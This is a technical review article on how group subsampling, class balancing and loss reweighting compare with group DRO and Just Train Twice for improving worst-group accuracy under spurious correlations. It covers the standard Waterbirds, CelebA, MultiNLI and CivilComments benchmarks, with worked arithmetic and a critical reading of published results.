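# Group Subsampling and Class Balancing as Baselines Against Spurious Correlations

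## What is a spurious correlation, and how can a dataset be balanced against it?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers rarely write its rules by hand. They collect training examples that already carry the correct label, choose a model (today usually a neural network) and adjust its parameters until its predictions match the labels. The ordinary way of doing this is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which minimizes the average loss over all n training examples:

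$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for input x, y is the correct label, and the loss ℓ grows as the prediction gets worse. Every example counts equally. This works well if the model is later used on the same kinds of inputs, in the same proportions as in training.

However, a model with a low average error may still have learned a poor rule. Gulls and ducks mostly appear in front of water in photographs, so a model can get most of its labels right from the background alone. A spurious correlation is a link like this between a feature and the label, which holds in most of the training data but not in every group the model must handle. Here the background is a spurious feature, while the bird's shape is a core feature because it predicts the label wherever the bird is.

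Image classifiers have recognized horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture and wolves by the snow behind them, as Delzer and Bender (2026) recount in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. A pneumonia detector relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays rather than on the lungs. Delzer and Bender complain that several research communities study this failure under separate names and seldom cite one another. The names include shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect, which is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unrelated signals.

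In statistics the word "spurious" has a stricter meaning, namely a correlation that is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and light at night, which vary together because both depend on the phase of the moon. Work on group robustness usually asks a more practical question: whether the correlation still holds where the model will be used. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, put this into symbols. Let a be the attribute, meaning the recorded property that goes with the label, such as the background. In the training data

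$$P(a \mid y, x_{core}) \gg P(a \mid x_{core}),$$

while at test time the two sides are equal. In the training photographs, in other words, knowing that a bird is a landbird makes a land background much more likely than it would otherwise be. In the test photographs it makes no difference.

Balancing also requires the correlation to have exceptions. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, defines spurious correlations so that one attribute value can occur in more than one class. For example, water can appear behind a few landbirds as well as behind waterbirds. If no background appeared with both kinds of bird, the training data would contain no examples with mismatched bird and background, and there would be nothing to balance with.

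### Groups and worst-group accuracy

A group consists of all examples that have the same class and attribute value. For example, two classes and two backgrounds make four groups, one of which is waterbirds on land. Within a class, the majority group is the one with the most training examples, and the others are minority groups.

Because average accuracy says little about small groups, researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest test accuracy among all groups:

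$$\text{WGA}(f)=\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

The sum counts the correct predictions on test examples from group g, and n_g is the number of test examples in that group. Some papers instead report worst-group error, which is one minus worst-group accuracy.

Average accuracy can be much higher than worst-group accuracy. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained standard networks with ERM until they fitted the training data almost perfectly. On Waterbirds, the bird dataset they built for this purpose, average test accuracy was 97.3% and worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%, so accuracy on the worst group was below the 50% expected from random guessing. The Waterbirds average weights each group by its share of the training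 set, and waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of that set, so misclassifying all of them would lower average accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

### The four usual benchmarks

Most of the evidence on balancing comes from four datasets, two of images and two of text. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) still call them the standard benchmarks in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. *SAGE* (2026), a method paper, also tests on Waterbirds and CelebA.

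Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs in an existing collection and pasting them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on its usual background. In the validation and test sets, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure. Some birds are mislabelled, and most papers leave these labels unchanged so that results stay comparable.

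In CelebA, the task is to decide whether a person has blond hair, and the attribute is gender. Blond men are the rare group, with only 180 in the test set. When they are the worst group, misclassifying one of them lowers worst-group accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The attribute is whether the second sentence contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing". These words are common in contradictions because of how crowd workers wrote the examples.

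CivilComments contains comments from online forums, which the model must classify as toxic or not. In the version most relevant here, the attribute is whether a comment mentions any of eight identity categories, such as female, black or Muslim. Another version treats each category as a separate attribute. Neither the results nor the group counts are directly comparable between the two versions. Yang and colleagues, who use eight attributes, list 148,304 training comments and a smallest group of 1,003.

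LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, list the number of training examples in every group:

| Dataset | Class | Usual or more common attribute value | Other attribute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird | land: 3,498 | water: 184 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird | water: 1,057 | land: 56 |
| CelebA | not blond | female: 71,629 | male: 66,874 |
| CelebA | blond | female: 22,880 | male: 1,387 |
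| MultiNLI | contradiction | no negation: 57,498 | negation: 11,158 |
| MultiNLI | entailment | no negation: 67,376 | negation: 1,521 |
| MultiNLI | neutral | no negation: 66,630 | negation: 1,992 |
| CivilComments | not toxic | no identity: 148,186 | identity: 90,337 |
| CivilComments | toxic | identity: 17,784 | no identity: 12,731 |

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) lists the same four numbers for Waterbirds but swaps both the species and the backgrounds, so the group of 56 appears as landbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, state that the 56 are waterbirds on land, which agrees with LaBonte and colleagues. The error affects only the names in the table.

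The four datasets differ in how well the spurious attribute predicts the label. On Waterbirds, a rule that looks only at the background gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training labels right, or 95%. On CelebA, about 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so the best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for everyone. The link is weaker still on CivilComments, where 16.4% of comments that mention an identity are toxic, against 7.9% of the rest. In MultiNLI, 76.1% of pairs with a negation word are contradictions, but only about 7% of pairs have one. Yang and colleagues list spurious correlation as a type of shift only for Waterbirds and CelebA. They class MultiNLI as attribute imbalance, in which some attribute values are rare, and CivilComments as attribute imbalance combined with class imbalance.

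### How the balancing procedures work

Balancing a dataset involves choosing whether to equalize the classes or the groups, and how to do it. Idrissi and colleagues abbreviate the names of these methods, ending them in Y for classes and G for groups.

Subsampling balances a dataset by discarding examples. To balance the classes, SUBY keeps every example in the smallest class and draws the same number at random, without replacement, from each of the other classes. This happens once, before training, and ordinary ERM then runs on the remaining examples. SUBG does the same with groups instead of classes.

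Balanced sampling keeps all the data and changes how often each example appears in training. Neural networks train on small batches of examples. RWY fills each place in a batch by picking a class, with equal probability for each, and then picking a random example from that class. The batches are therefore balanced on average, though any single batch may not be. RWG does the same with groups instead of classes.

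Loss weighting multiplies each example's loss by a factor, without changing the data or the order in which examples are drawn. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) uses the factor 1/p, where p is the share of the training set in the example's group. To balance classes, LaBonte and colleagues multiply the loss of minority-class examples by the ratio of the larger class's size to the smaller's, which is 3.31 on Waterbirds. These factors stay fixed during training, whereas group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), a more elaborate method, keeps shifting weight to the groups with the highest loss.

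SUBY, RWY and class-based loss weighting need only class labels, which every supervised dataset has. SUBG, RWG and group-based loss weighting need group labels for the whole training set, so somebody must record an attribute such as background or gender for every example, including those that subsampling later discards. None of these methods needs group labels once the model is in use. However, Idrissi and colleagues used a validation set with group labels to choose hyperparameters for every method they tested, including the class-based ones.

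Papers name these procedures inconsistently, and the same word can refer to two different things. Idrissi and colleagues call balanced sampling "reweighting", although it involves no weights in the loss. LaBonte and colleagues call it "upsampling", and they call subsampling "subsetting". In their 2019 paper, Sagawa and colleagues define a baseline called "upweighting" with weights, but they train it by drawing each group with equal probability, which makes it balanced sampling. In their 2020 paper, they use "upweighting" and "reweighting" for actual weights in the loss. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which describes a software library, uses "re-sampling" for discarding data, though a reader might expect the term to mean balanced sampling.

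| What happens to the data | Abbreviations | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Discard examples once, before training | SUBY, SUBG | subsetting, downsampling, undersampling, down-sizing, re-sampling |
| Keep everything, draw balanced batches | RWY, RWG | reweighting, upsampling, upweighting; oversampling is a close relative |
| Keep everything, multiply the loss | none in common use | upweighting, reweighting, importance weighting, cost-sensitive learning |

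Checking what a paper did is usually safer than trusting the method's name. Below, "reweighting" refers to both balanced sampling and loss weighting, since both keep all the data.

### The arithmetic of group balancing

Subsampling by group is drastic, because the smallest group sets the size of all the others. Waterbirds has four groups and the smallest contains 56 images, so SUBG keeps 4 × 56 = 224 of 4,795. Of the 3,498 landbirds on land, 3,442 go. On CelebA it keeps 4 × 1,387 = 5,548 of 162,770 portraits. The same calculation for all four datasets gives:

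| Dataset | Full training set | Kept by SUBY | Kept by SUBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 2,226 (46%) | 224 (4.7%) |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 48,534 (30%) | 5,548 (3.4%) |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 205,866 (99.9%) | 9,126 (4.4%) |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | 61,030 (23%) | 50,924 (19%) |

SUBY removes almost no data from MultiNLI because the three classes are already nearly equal in size. On CivilComments, the two procedures keep similar amounts of data because even the smallest group has 12,731 comments.

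Loss weighting discards no examples, but it weights them very unequally. On Waterbirds, the factor 1/p is 4,795/56, or about 85.6, for a waterbird on land and 4,795/3,498, or about 1.4, for a landbird on land. Each waterbird on land therefore counts about 62 times as much as each landbird on land.

Balanced sampling reaches the same ratio by repeating examples. Under RWG, the chance of drawing a particular waterbird on land is 1/4 × 1/56, or 1 in 224, and the chance of drawing a particular landbird on land is 1/4 × 1/3,498, or 1 in 13,992. Over 4,795 draws, the length of one ordinary pass through the data, each waterbird on land comes up about 21 times on average, while each landbird on land comes up about once every three passes.

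The ratios agree because the two procedures have the same objective on average. The share p of a group is n_g/n, where n_g now counts its training examples, so the weighted loss simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{n}{n_{g(i)}}\,\ell_i=\sum_{g}\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i,$$

where g(i) is the group of example i. The right-hand side is the sum of the groups' average losses, in which a group of 56 has the same say as a group of 3,498. The expected loss under balanced sampling is this sum divided by the number of groups, and a constant factor does not change which model minimizes it. SUBG, too, gives each group an equal say. What differs is the material: 224 images that each appear once per pass, or all 4,795 with a few of them repeated over and over.

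Balancing the groups stops the background from predicting the class. In the full training set, 3,498 of the 3,554 birds on land are landbirds, so a model that detects a land background can predict "landbird" and be right 98.4% of the time. After SUBG, 56 landbirds and 56 waterbirds remain on land, and the same prediction is right 50% of the time. For water backgrounds, the share of waterbirds falls from 85.2% to 50%. A model can then lower its average loss on the balanced data only by using something other than the background, such as the bird's shape. Reweighting gives the same percentages if one counts weighted examples or draws instead of images.

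Group balancing does more than is necessary to break this link. Keeping 184 landbirds and 56 waterbirds on each background would also break it. Landbirds would then make up 76.7% of the images on both land and water, so the background would carry no information about the class. (The Waterbirds test set has this form, with 2,225 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background.) This would leave 480 images instead of 224. SUBG discards the other 256 to make the two classes equal in size as well. Balancing only the classes does not in general remove the link between class and attribute.

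### History: the older problem of class imbalance

The techniques come from work on class imbalance, where one class (fraudulent calls, say, or oil spills in satellite images) has far fewer examples than another and attributes play no part. In 2000 Japkowicz, in *Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets*, compared random oversampling of the small class with random undersampling, or "down-sizing", of the large one, using small neural networks on 125 artificial problems. Both helped, and undersampling did better as the datasets grew. Japkowicz and Stephen (2002) systematically linked such artificial problems to real ones and extended the question to decision trees and support vector machines. Drummond and Holte, in *C4.5, Class Imbalance, and Cost Sensitivity*, also argued for undersampling, using decision trees. For deep image classifiers Buda, Maki and Mazurowski (2017), in *A systematic study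 of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion: oversampling was best in almost every setting, while undersampling was generally poor and often worse than doing nothing. They did not test loss weighting because they considered it equivalent to oversampling. They measured how well a model separates the classes overall, so we cannot infer from their result how undersampling affects a rare group inside a class. Sagawa and colleagues cited the study in 2019 as their reason for choosing balanced sampling as a baseline. They did not try discarding examples from the majority groups until their 2020 paper, and Idrissi and colleagues later named that procedure SUBG.

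## What do the more elaborate methods do, and how do they relate to reweighting?

In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues used balanced sampling as a baseline for group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. Just Train Twice (JTT), which followed in 2021, has the same goal but does not need group labels on the training set. Both methods put weights on training examples, so they are closer to simple reweighting than their descriptions suggest.

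### The group DRO objective and algorithm

Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss over the training examples of group g, for a model with parameters θ. Group DRO looks for the parameters that make the largest of these averages as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)\;=\;\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g} q_g\,L_g(\theta)$$

On the right, the weights q are non-negative and sum to one, so each q describes a possible mixture of the groups at test time. The two sides are equal because a weighted average of group losses cannot exceed the largest of them. Distributionally robust optimization means training for the worst case in a set of possible test distributions, and here that set contains every mixture of the groups.

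The algorithm alternates between updating the weights and updating the model. It starts with equal weights. At each step it measures the group losses on a batch, multiplies each group's weight by the exponential of a step size η times the group's loss, and divides by the total so that the weights again sum to one:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}$$

It then takes an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$. (In the original version, each step draws one group at random and one example from it, and updates only that group's weight before renormalizing.)

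Here are two updates with invented losses for the four Waterbirds groups and η = 1:

| Group | First loss | Weight after first update | Second loss | Weight after second update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| landbirds on land | 0.1 | 0.129 | 0.2 | 0.081 |
| landbirds on water | 0.5 | 0.192 | 0.4 | 0.148 |
| waterbirds on water | 0.3 | 0.157 | 0.3 | 0.109 |
| waterbirds on land | 1.5 | 0.522 | 0.9 | 0.662 |

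Every group starts with a weight of 0.25. For waterbirds on land, 0.25 × e^1.5 is 1.120. The same products for all four groups sum to 2.146, so this group's new weight is 1.120/2.146, or 0.522. The gradient step then gives this group the most weight, and its loss falls to 0.9. Its weight still rises in the second update, because the weights depend on the sum of all losses so far and this group still has the highest loss. The weights stop changing only when all groups have the same loss. The step size of 1 used here is far larger than the default of 0.01, with which the first update would move the weight of waterbirds on land from 0.250 to 0.252.

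The update does not use group size. Waterbirds on land gain weight because the model does badly on them, and a small group with a low loss would lose weight. If η is zero, the weights stay equal and the procedure reduces to group-balanced sampling (RWG). *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) keeps the weights equal for the first epochs (passes through the data) as a warm-up, because group DRO is sensitive to the random starting point and to noisy minority examples early in training.

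Sagawa and colleagues proved that the algorithm's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after T steps if the loss is convex, meaning that it has no local minima other than the global one. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the evidence for them is experimental.

### What the original experiments found

The experiments date from 2019. They used two networks that were standard then, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, both already pretrained on other data. The main finding was that group DRO needs strong regularization, meaning any measure that keeps a model from fitting its training data perfectly. One such measure is an ℓ2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared size of the parameters to the loss. Another is early stopping. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, with ERM first and group DRO second:

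| Setting | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularization, long training | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | no improvement over the default |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

In the first row, ERM and group DRO both fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group. The worst group's training loss was therefore close to zero, and group DRO had almost nothing to improve. Its worst-group accuracy was no better than ERM's on CelebA and only slightly better on MultiNLI, but it was 17 points higher on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues describe group DRO as no better than ERM in this setting, which does not fit the Waterbirds result.

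With a strong penalty, the model can no longer fit every training example, and the objective determines which errors remain. On Waterbirds, ERM then got only 35.7% of the worst group's training examples right, against 97.5% for group DRO. The early-stopping row exaggerates group DRO's advantage, though, because the image models in that row trained for a single epoch, which is very little for ERM on a dataset of 4,795 images.

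A fairer comparison comes from a further experiment, in which Sagawa and colleagues tuned the penalty and the stopping point separately for each method and added group-balanced sampling:

| Worst-group test accuracy | ERM | Balanced sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, balanced sampling achieved most of the improvement over ERM. It scored 5.6 points below group DRO on CelebA, but that gap is only about one and a half times the standard error of the difference, assuming the two errors are independent. The standard error accounts for the small number of test images but not for variation between training runs. On MultiNLI, however, balanced sampling did worse than ERM and almost 13 points worse than group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues attribute to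 overemphasis on the rarest group.

Group DRO also had an extra setting to tune. Accuracy on small groups tends to be much lower in testing than in training. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, with C chosen on the validation set. At C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. The unadjusted 84.6% is below the 88.0% of balanced sampling, although it comes from a narrower search. Part of group DRO's lead on Waterbirds may therefore come from an adjustment that depends on group size.

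Group DRO needs some group label for every training example, but the groups do not have to be exactly right. For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the correct attribute.

### Just Train Twice

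Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a way to do without those labels:

1. Train a first model with ERM for a small number of epochs, T.
2. Collect all training examples that this model misclassifies. They form the error set.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in the error set λ times and every other example once.
4. Train a second model on this set with ERM.

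The method assumes that a briefly trained or strongly regularized model learns the spurious correlation first, so its errors are mostly examples where the correlation fails. If the first training goes on too long, the model also memorizes these exceptions, and the error set may be empty. Liu and colleagues used a validation set with group labels to choose T = 60 and λ = 100 for Waterbirds, T = 1 and λ = 50 for CelebA, and T = 2 and λ = 6 for the two text datasets. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%.

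They then used the training group labels, which the method does not use, to check which examples were in the error sets. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). These made up 19.1% of the error set, compared with 1.2% of the training data. The assumption held much less well on MultiNLI, where the worst group's share rose only from 1.0% to 2.2%.

Early errors also identify examples of rare classes. The published rates imply that the Waterbirds error set held about 257 images, more than half of them waterbirds on water, for which the background is a correct clue. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first model misclassified these because waterbirds are the smaller class. When these images were left out of the error set, and so not repeated in training, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Swapping each image in the error set for a random one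 from the same group gave 86.0%, so the choice of individual images hardly mattered.

What JTT does on Waterbirds is thus close to reweighting the groups. Repeating those 257 images 100 times produces a training set with roughly these shares:

| Group | Original share | Share in JTT's second training |
|---|---|---|
| landbirds on land | 73% | 13% |
| landbirds on water | 4% | 23% |
| waterbirds on water | 22% | 48% |
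| waterbirds on land | 1% | 16% |

Waterbirds now make up about 56% of the images with land backgrounds, up from 1.6%, and 68% of those with water backgrounds, down from 85.2%. The background has lost most of its value for predicting the type of bird, even though nobody labelled it in the training set.

On CivilComments, JTT may do little more than balance the classes. Toxic comments that mention an identity were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, while non-toxic ones were at most 0.09 times as common. Liu and colleagues themselves note that balancing the labels gave worst-group accuracy comparable to group DRO's here.

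### Both methods set weights on training examples

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, define a class of methods that covers all of these. At step t, a method in this class gives example i a weight $q_i^{(t)}$ and reduces the weighted loss $\sum_i q_i^{(t)}\ell_i$. The methods differ only in how they set the weights. With K groups, and with |E| examples in JTT's error set, the weights are:

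| Method | Weight of example i in group g | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | $1/n$ | nothing |
| Group-based loss weighting; RWG on average | $1/(K n_g)$ | group size |
| JTT, second training | $\lambda/(n+(\lambda-1)\lvert E\rvert)$ in the error set, $1/(n+(\lambda-1)\lvert E\rvert)$ outside it | errors of the first model |
| Group DRO | $q_g^{(t)}/n_g$ | group losses so far |

Zhai and colleagues use this common form to show that, under certain conditions, the choice of weights makes no difference in models that fit all their training data.

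### Is group DRO equivalent to training on a reweighted dataset?

Sagawa and colleagues gave a theoretical argument for preferring group DRO to fixed weights. If the loss is convex, the group DRO solution also minimizes the weighted loss for some fixed set of weights. If the loss is non-convex, such weights may not exist. In their example with two data points, the group DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while minimizing any weighted loss leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0. Even when suitable weights exist, finding them requires solving the group DRO problem.

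Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, examined how much of the equivalence survives without convexity. Suppose there are finitely many groups, θ* is a local minimum of the group DRO objective, and every group's loss is differentiable there. Then there are non-negative weights $\lambda_g$, summing to one, such that

$$\sum_g \lambda_g\,\nabla L_g(\theta^*)=0.$$

The local minimum θ* of the largest group loss is also a stationary point (a point with zero gradient) of the loss on a suitably reweighted dataset. If no weights made that gradient zero, a small step in some direction would lower every group loss, including the largest, so θ* could not be a local minimum.

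They also proved a converse result, that any local minimum of a weighted loss is a local minimum of a modified group DRO problem, which minimizes the largest value of $L_g(\theta)-r_g$. The constants $r_g$, which they call calibration constants, are the group losses at that minimum. Choosing fixed weights is therefore an implicit judgement about how much loss is acceptable in each group.

The first result guarantees only a stationary point, which may not be a minimum when the losses are not convex. Słowik and Bottou illustrate this with a single parameter w and two losses, tanh(1 + w) and tanh(1 − w), plus a tiny term that can be ignored here. At w = 0 both losses equal 0.76, and moving in either direction raises one of them, so this is the group DRO solution. With equal weights, w = 0 is a local maximum of the average loss, which falls to 0.02 at w = 3, where the two losses are 1.00 and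 −0.96. With unequal weights, the gradient at w = 0 is not zero, so w = 0 is not a stationary point.

This example is as much a problem for the usual group DRO algorithm as for fixed weights, because that algorithm also takes gradient steps on a weighted loss and so would also move away from w = 0. Słowik and Bottou conclude that running such an algorithm is not substantially different in practice from minimizing the loss on a well-chosen mixture of the groups. They add that such cases are probably rare in very large networks, based on earlier observations of how networks train rather than on a benchmark comparison.

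The result guarantees that some mixture exists, but not that its shares are equal, so it does not make group DRO equivalent to RWG or SUBG. It also concerns training loss, so two procedures it links may still differ in test accuracy.

### What fixed balancing lacks

Fixed balancing sets its weights by group size alone. On MultiNLI, an entailment with a negation word counts 44 times as much as one without, however well the model already handles either group. Group DRO can reduce a weight once it is no longer needed. Idrissi and colleagues later found that MultiNLI was the only dataset where group DRO clearly outperformed balancing, and they suspect this flexibility is the reason. Negation words are a clue in only a small part of that dataset, so removing the correlation completely may hurt more than it helps.

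Weights that respond to loss also have problems, especially without group labels. When Liu and colleagues recomputed JTT's error set during the second training run on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with updates every 50 epochs but 77.1% with updates every 10. A related method, which always trains on the examples with the highest current loss, kept switching between groups, and at times it selected only about a fifth of the worst group.

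Even with correct group labels, a high loss can mean that a group is impossible to predict well. Słowik and Bottou give the example of a group photographed with bad cameras. Group DRO would concentrate on that group and improve its predictions little, while accuracy on all other groups fell sharply. They suggest setting each constant $r_g$ to the lowest loss that the model can reach when trained for that group alone. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to patients who have had different medical tests, and estimate the lowest achievable losses by cross-validation. In the invented example above, suppose that the loss for waterbirds on land could not get below 1.4, while the other groups could reach 0.1. The largest excess in the first update would then be 0.4, for landbirds on water, so that group would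 gain the most weight.

The weights can also concentrate too much. In an experiment with nine groups, *STaR-DRO* (2026) reports that an extreme setting put over 94% of the weight on two groups, which discarded useful information about the rest. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) describes the weights collapsing onto a single hard group when the step size is large and the dataset is small. One of its groups had five training scans. To counter this, it adds a penalty that pulls the weights towards equality, and therefore towards ordinary group balancing.

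## Did simple balancing match these methods in a direct comparison?

Idrissi and colleagues compared four balancing methods with ERM, JTT and group DRO, using the same tuning procedure for all seven. The group-balancing methods did about as well as group DRO on three of the four usual benchmarks but clearly worse on MultiNLI. Their paper appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in the proceedings of the first Conference on Causal Learning and Reasoning in 2022.

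### How the experiment worked

They used the same two kinds of network as Sagawa and colleagues did in 2019: a ResNet-50 pretrained on the photo collection ImageNet, and BERT, pretrained on books and English Wikipedia. They drew 50 random combinations of hyperparameters for each method on each dataset and trained with each combination five times, for a total of 7,000 training runs. The five repeats differed in the order of the data, the random subsample and the starting values of the last layer.

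Training lasted 360 epochs on Waterbirds, 60 on CelebA and 7 on the text datasets. Idrissi and colleagues then picked the combination and the epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so tuning used validation group labels for every method.

Each method got 50 combinations of settings, but the searches were not quite equal. On the image datasets, ERM and the balancing methods had three learning rates, five strengths of weight decay (a form of ℓ2 penalty) and seven batch sizes, or 105 possible combinations. JTT also had six values of λ, which makes at least 630, so 50 draws covered a much smaller share of its range. Group DRO had the same 105 combinations as the balancing methods because its step size η was fixed at 0.1. Its search left out the adjustment for group size that Sagawa and colleagues had tuned in 2019. The design may therefore slightly understate the performance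 of JTT and group DRO.

### The results

The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over the five repeats:

| Method | Training group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 73.5 |
| JTT | no | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 74.1 |
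| RWY | no | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 76.2 |
| SUBY | no | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 69.6 |
| RWG | yes | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 78.4 |
| SUBG | yes | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | yes | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 80.5 |

SUBG is 1.7 points below group DRO on average, and MultiNLI accounts for all of that gap. On the other three datasets, SUBG averages 82.2%, while RWG and group DRO both average 81.3%. Among the methods that don't use group labels for the training data, RWY is 2.1 points above JTT, which trains two models. ERM is also much closer to the other methods than it was in the 2019 experiments, which is relevant to whether earlier comparisons were fair.

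Idrissi and colleagues tested the differences between methods for significance with the Alexander-Govern test at the 5% level. According to the documentation of the SciPy library, this test checks whether several means are equal when the samples may have different variances, and it assumes independent samples from normal distributions. They applied it separately to the four methods that don't use training group labels and the three that do. Differences were significant in only two cases. On MultiNLI, group DRO was better than RWG and SUBG, and on CivilComments, SUBY was worse than ERM, JTT and RWY.

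Elsewhere, "matched" means that five runs per method were too few to show a difference, which is weaker than showing that the methods are equally good. On CelebA, group DRO is 1.3 points ahead of SUBG, and the reported spreads give a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 points in favour of SUBG to about 4 points in favour of group DRO. SUBY's shortfalls on Waterbirds and MultiNLI are also close to the threshold for significance.

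The spreads don't include the noise from which 50 combinations each method happened to get. The MultiNLI results give an idea of its size. SUBY discards only 309 of the 206,175 training pairs there, so it is nearly the same procedure as ERM, yet it scored 64.9% and ERM scored 67.6%, a gap more than three times its standard error. If two nearly identical procedures can end up 2.7 points apart, then SUBG's 2.0-point lead over group DRO on Waterbirds is weak evidence of a real difference, and so is group DRO's lead on CelebA. The 9.1-point gap between group DRO and SUBG on MultiNLI is harder to attribute to this noise.

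An independent comparison by Yang and colleagues supports the main result for reweighting. With group labels available throughout, group-based loss weighting reached 86.9% on Waterbirds and 89.7% on CelebA, compared with 78.6% and 89.0% for group DRO. They chose both methods' models by worst-group accuracy on the test set itself, to find the best each method could do, so these scores are optimistic. Balanced sampling did less well, at 77.7% on Waterbirds and 87.4% on CelebA. They did not test SUBG.

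### Why was group DRO better on MultiNLI?

Idrissi and colleagues point to the greater flexibility of group DRO's weights and also to the data lost when a mild correlation is removed completely. SUBG keeps only 4.4% of the pairs, and they argue that reweighting has a similar effect when training stops early, because the model has then seen only some of the majority examples.

They give a formula for the number of different majority examples that a model has seen after k random draws from a group of N:

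$$N\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)^{k}\right)$$

According to the paper, the best RWG model on CelebA stopped after 3 epochs and had seen only 44% of the majority examples. But the formula gives 44% after one epoch and more than 80% after three. The paper's list of hyperparameters also gives a different stopping point for the best RWG run, 6.2 epochs.

The same formula raises a problem for the explanation of the MultiNLI results. The best RWG runs there stopped after two epochs, having trained on about 126,000 different pairs without a negation word, while SUBG keeps 4,563. RWG used nearly 28 times as many such pairs and scored only 0.7 points higher, so lost data is unlikely to be the main reason for the shortfall. Complete decorrelation could still be harmful in itself, but Idrissi and colleagues did not test this, for instance by varying how common the negation words are. They illustrate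 the idea with a single sentence pair, which they call cherry-picked. The group DRO model relied on the word "remembering", which conflicts with "forgot" in the second sentence, and classified the pair correctly, but the RWG and SUBG models did not.

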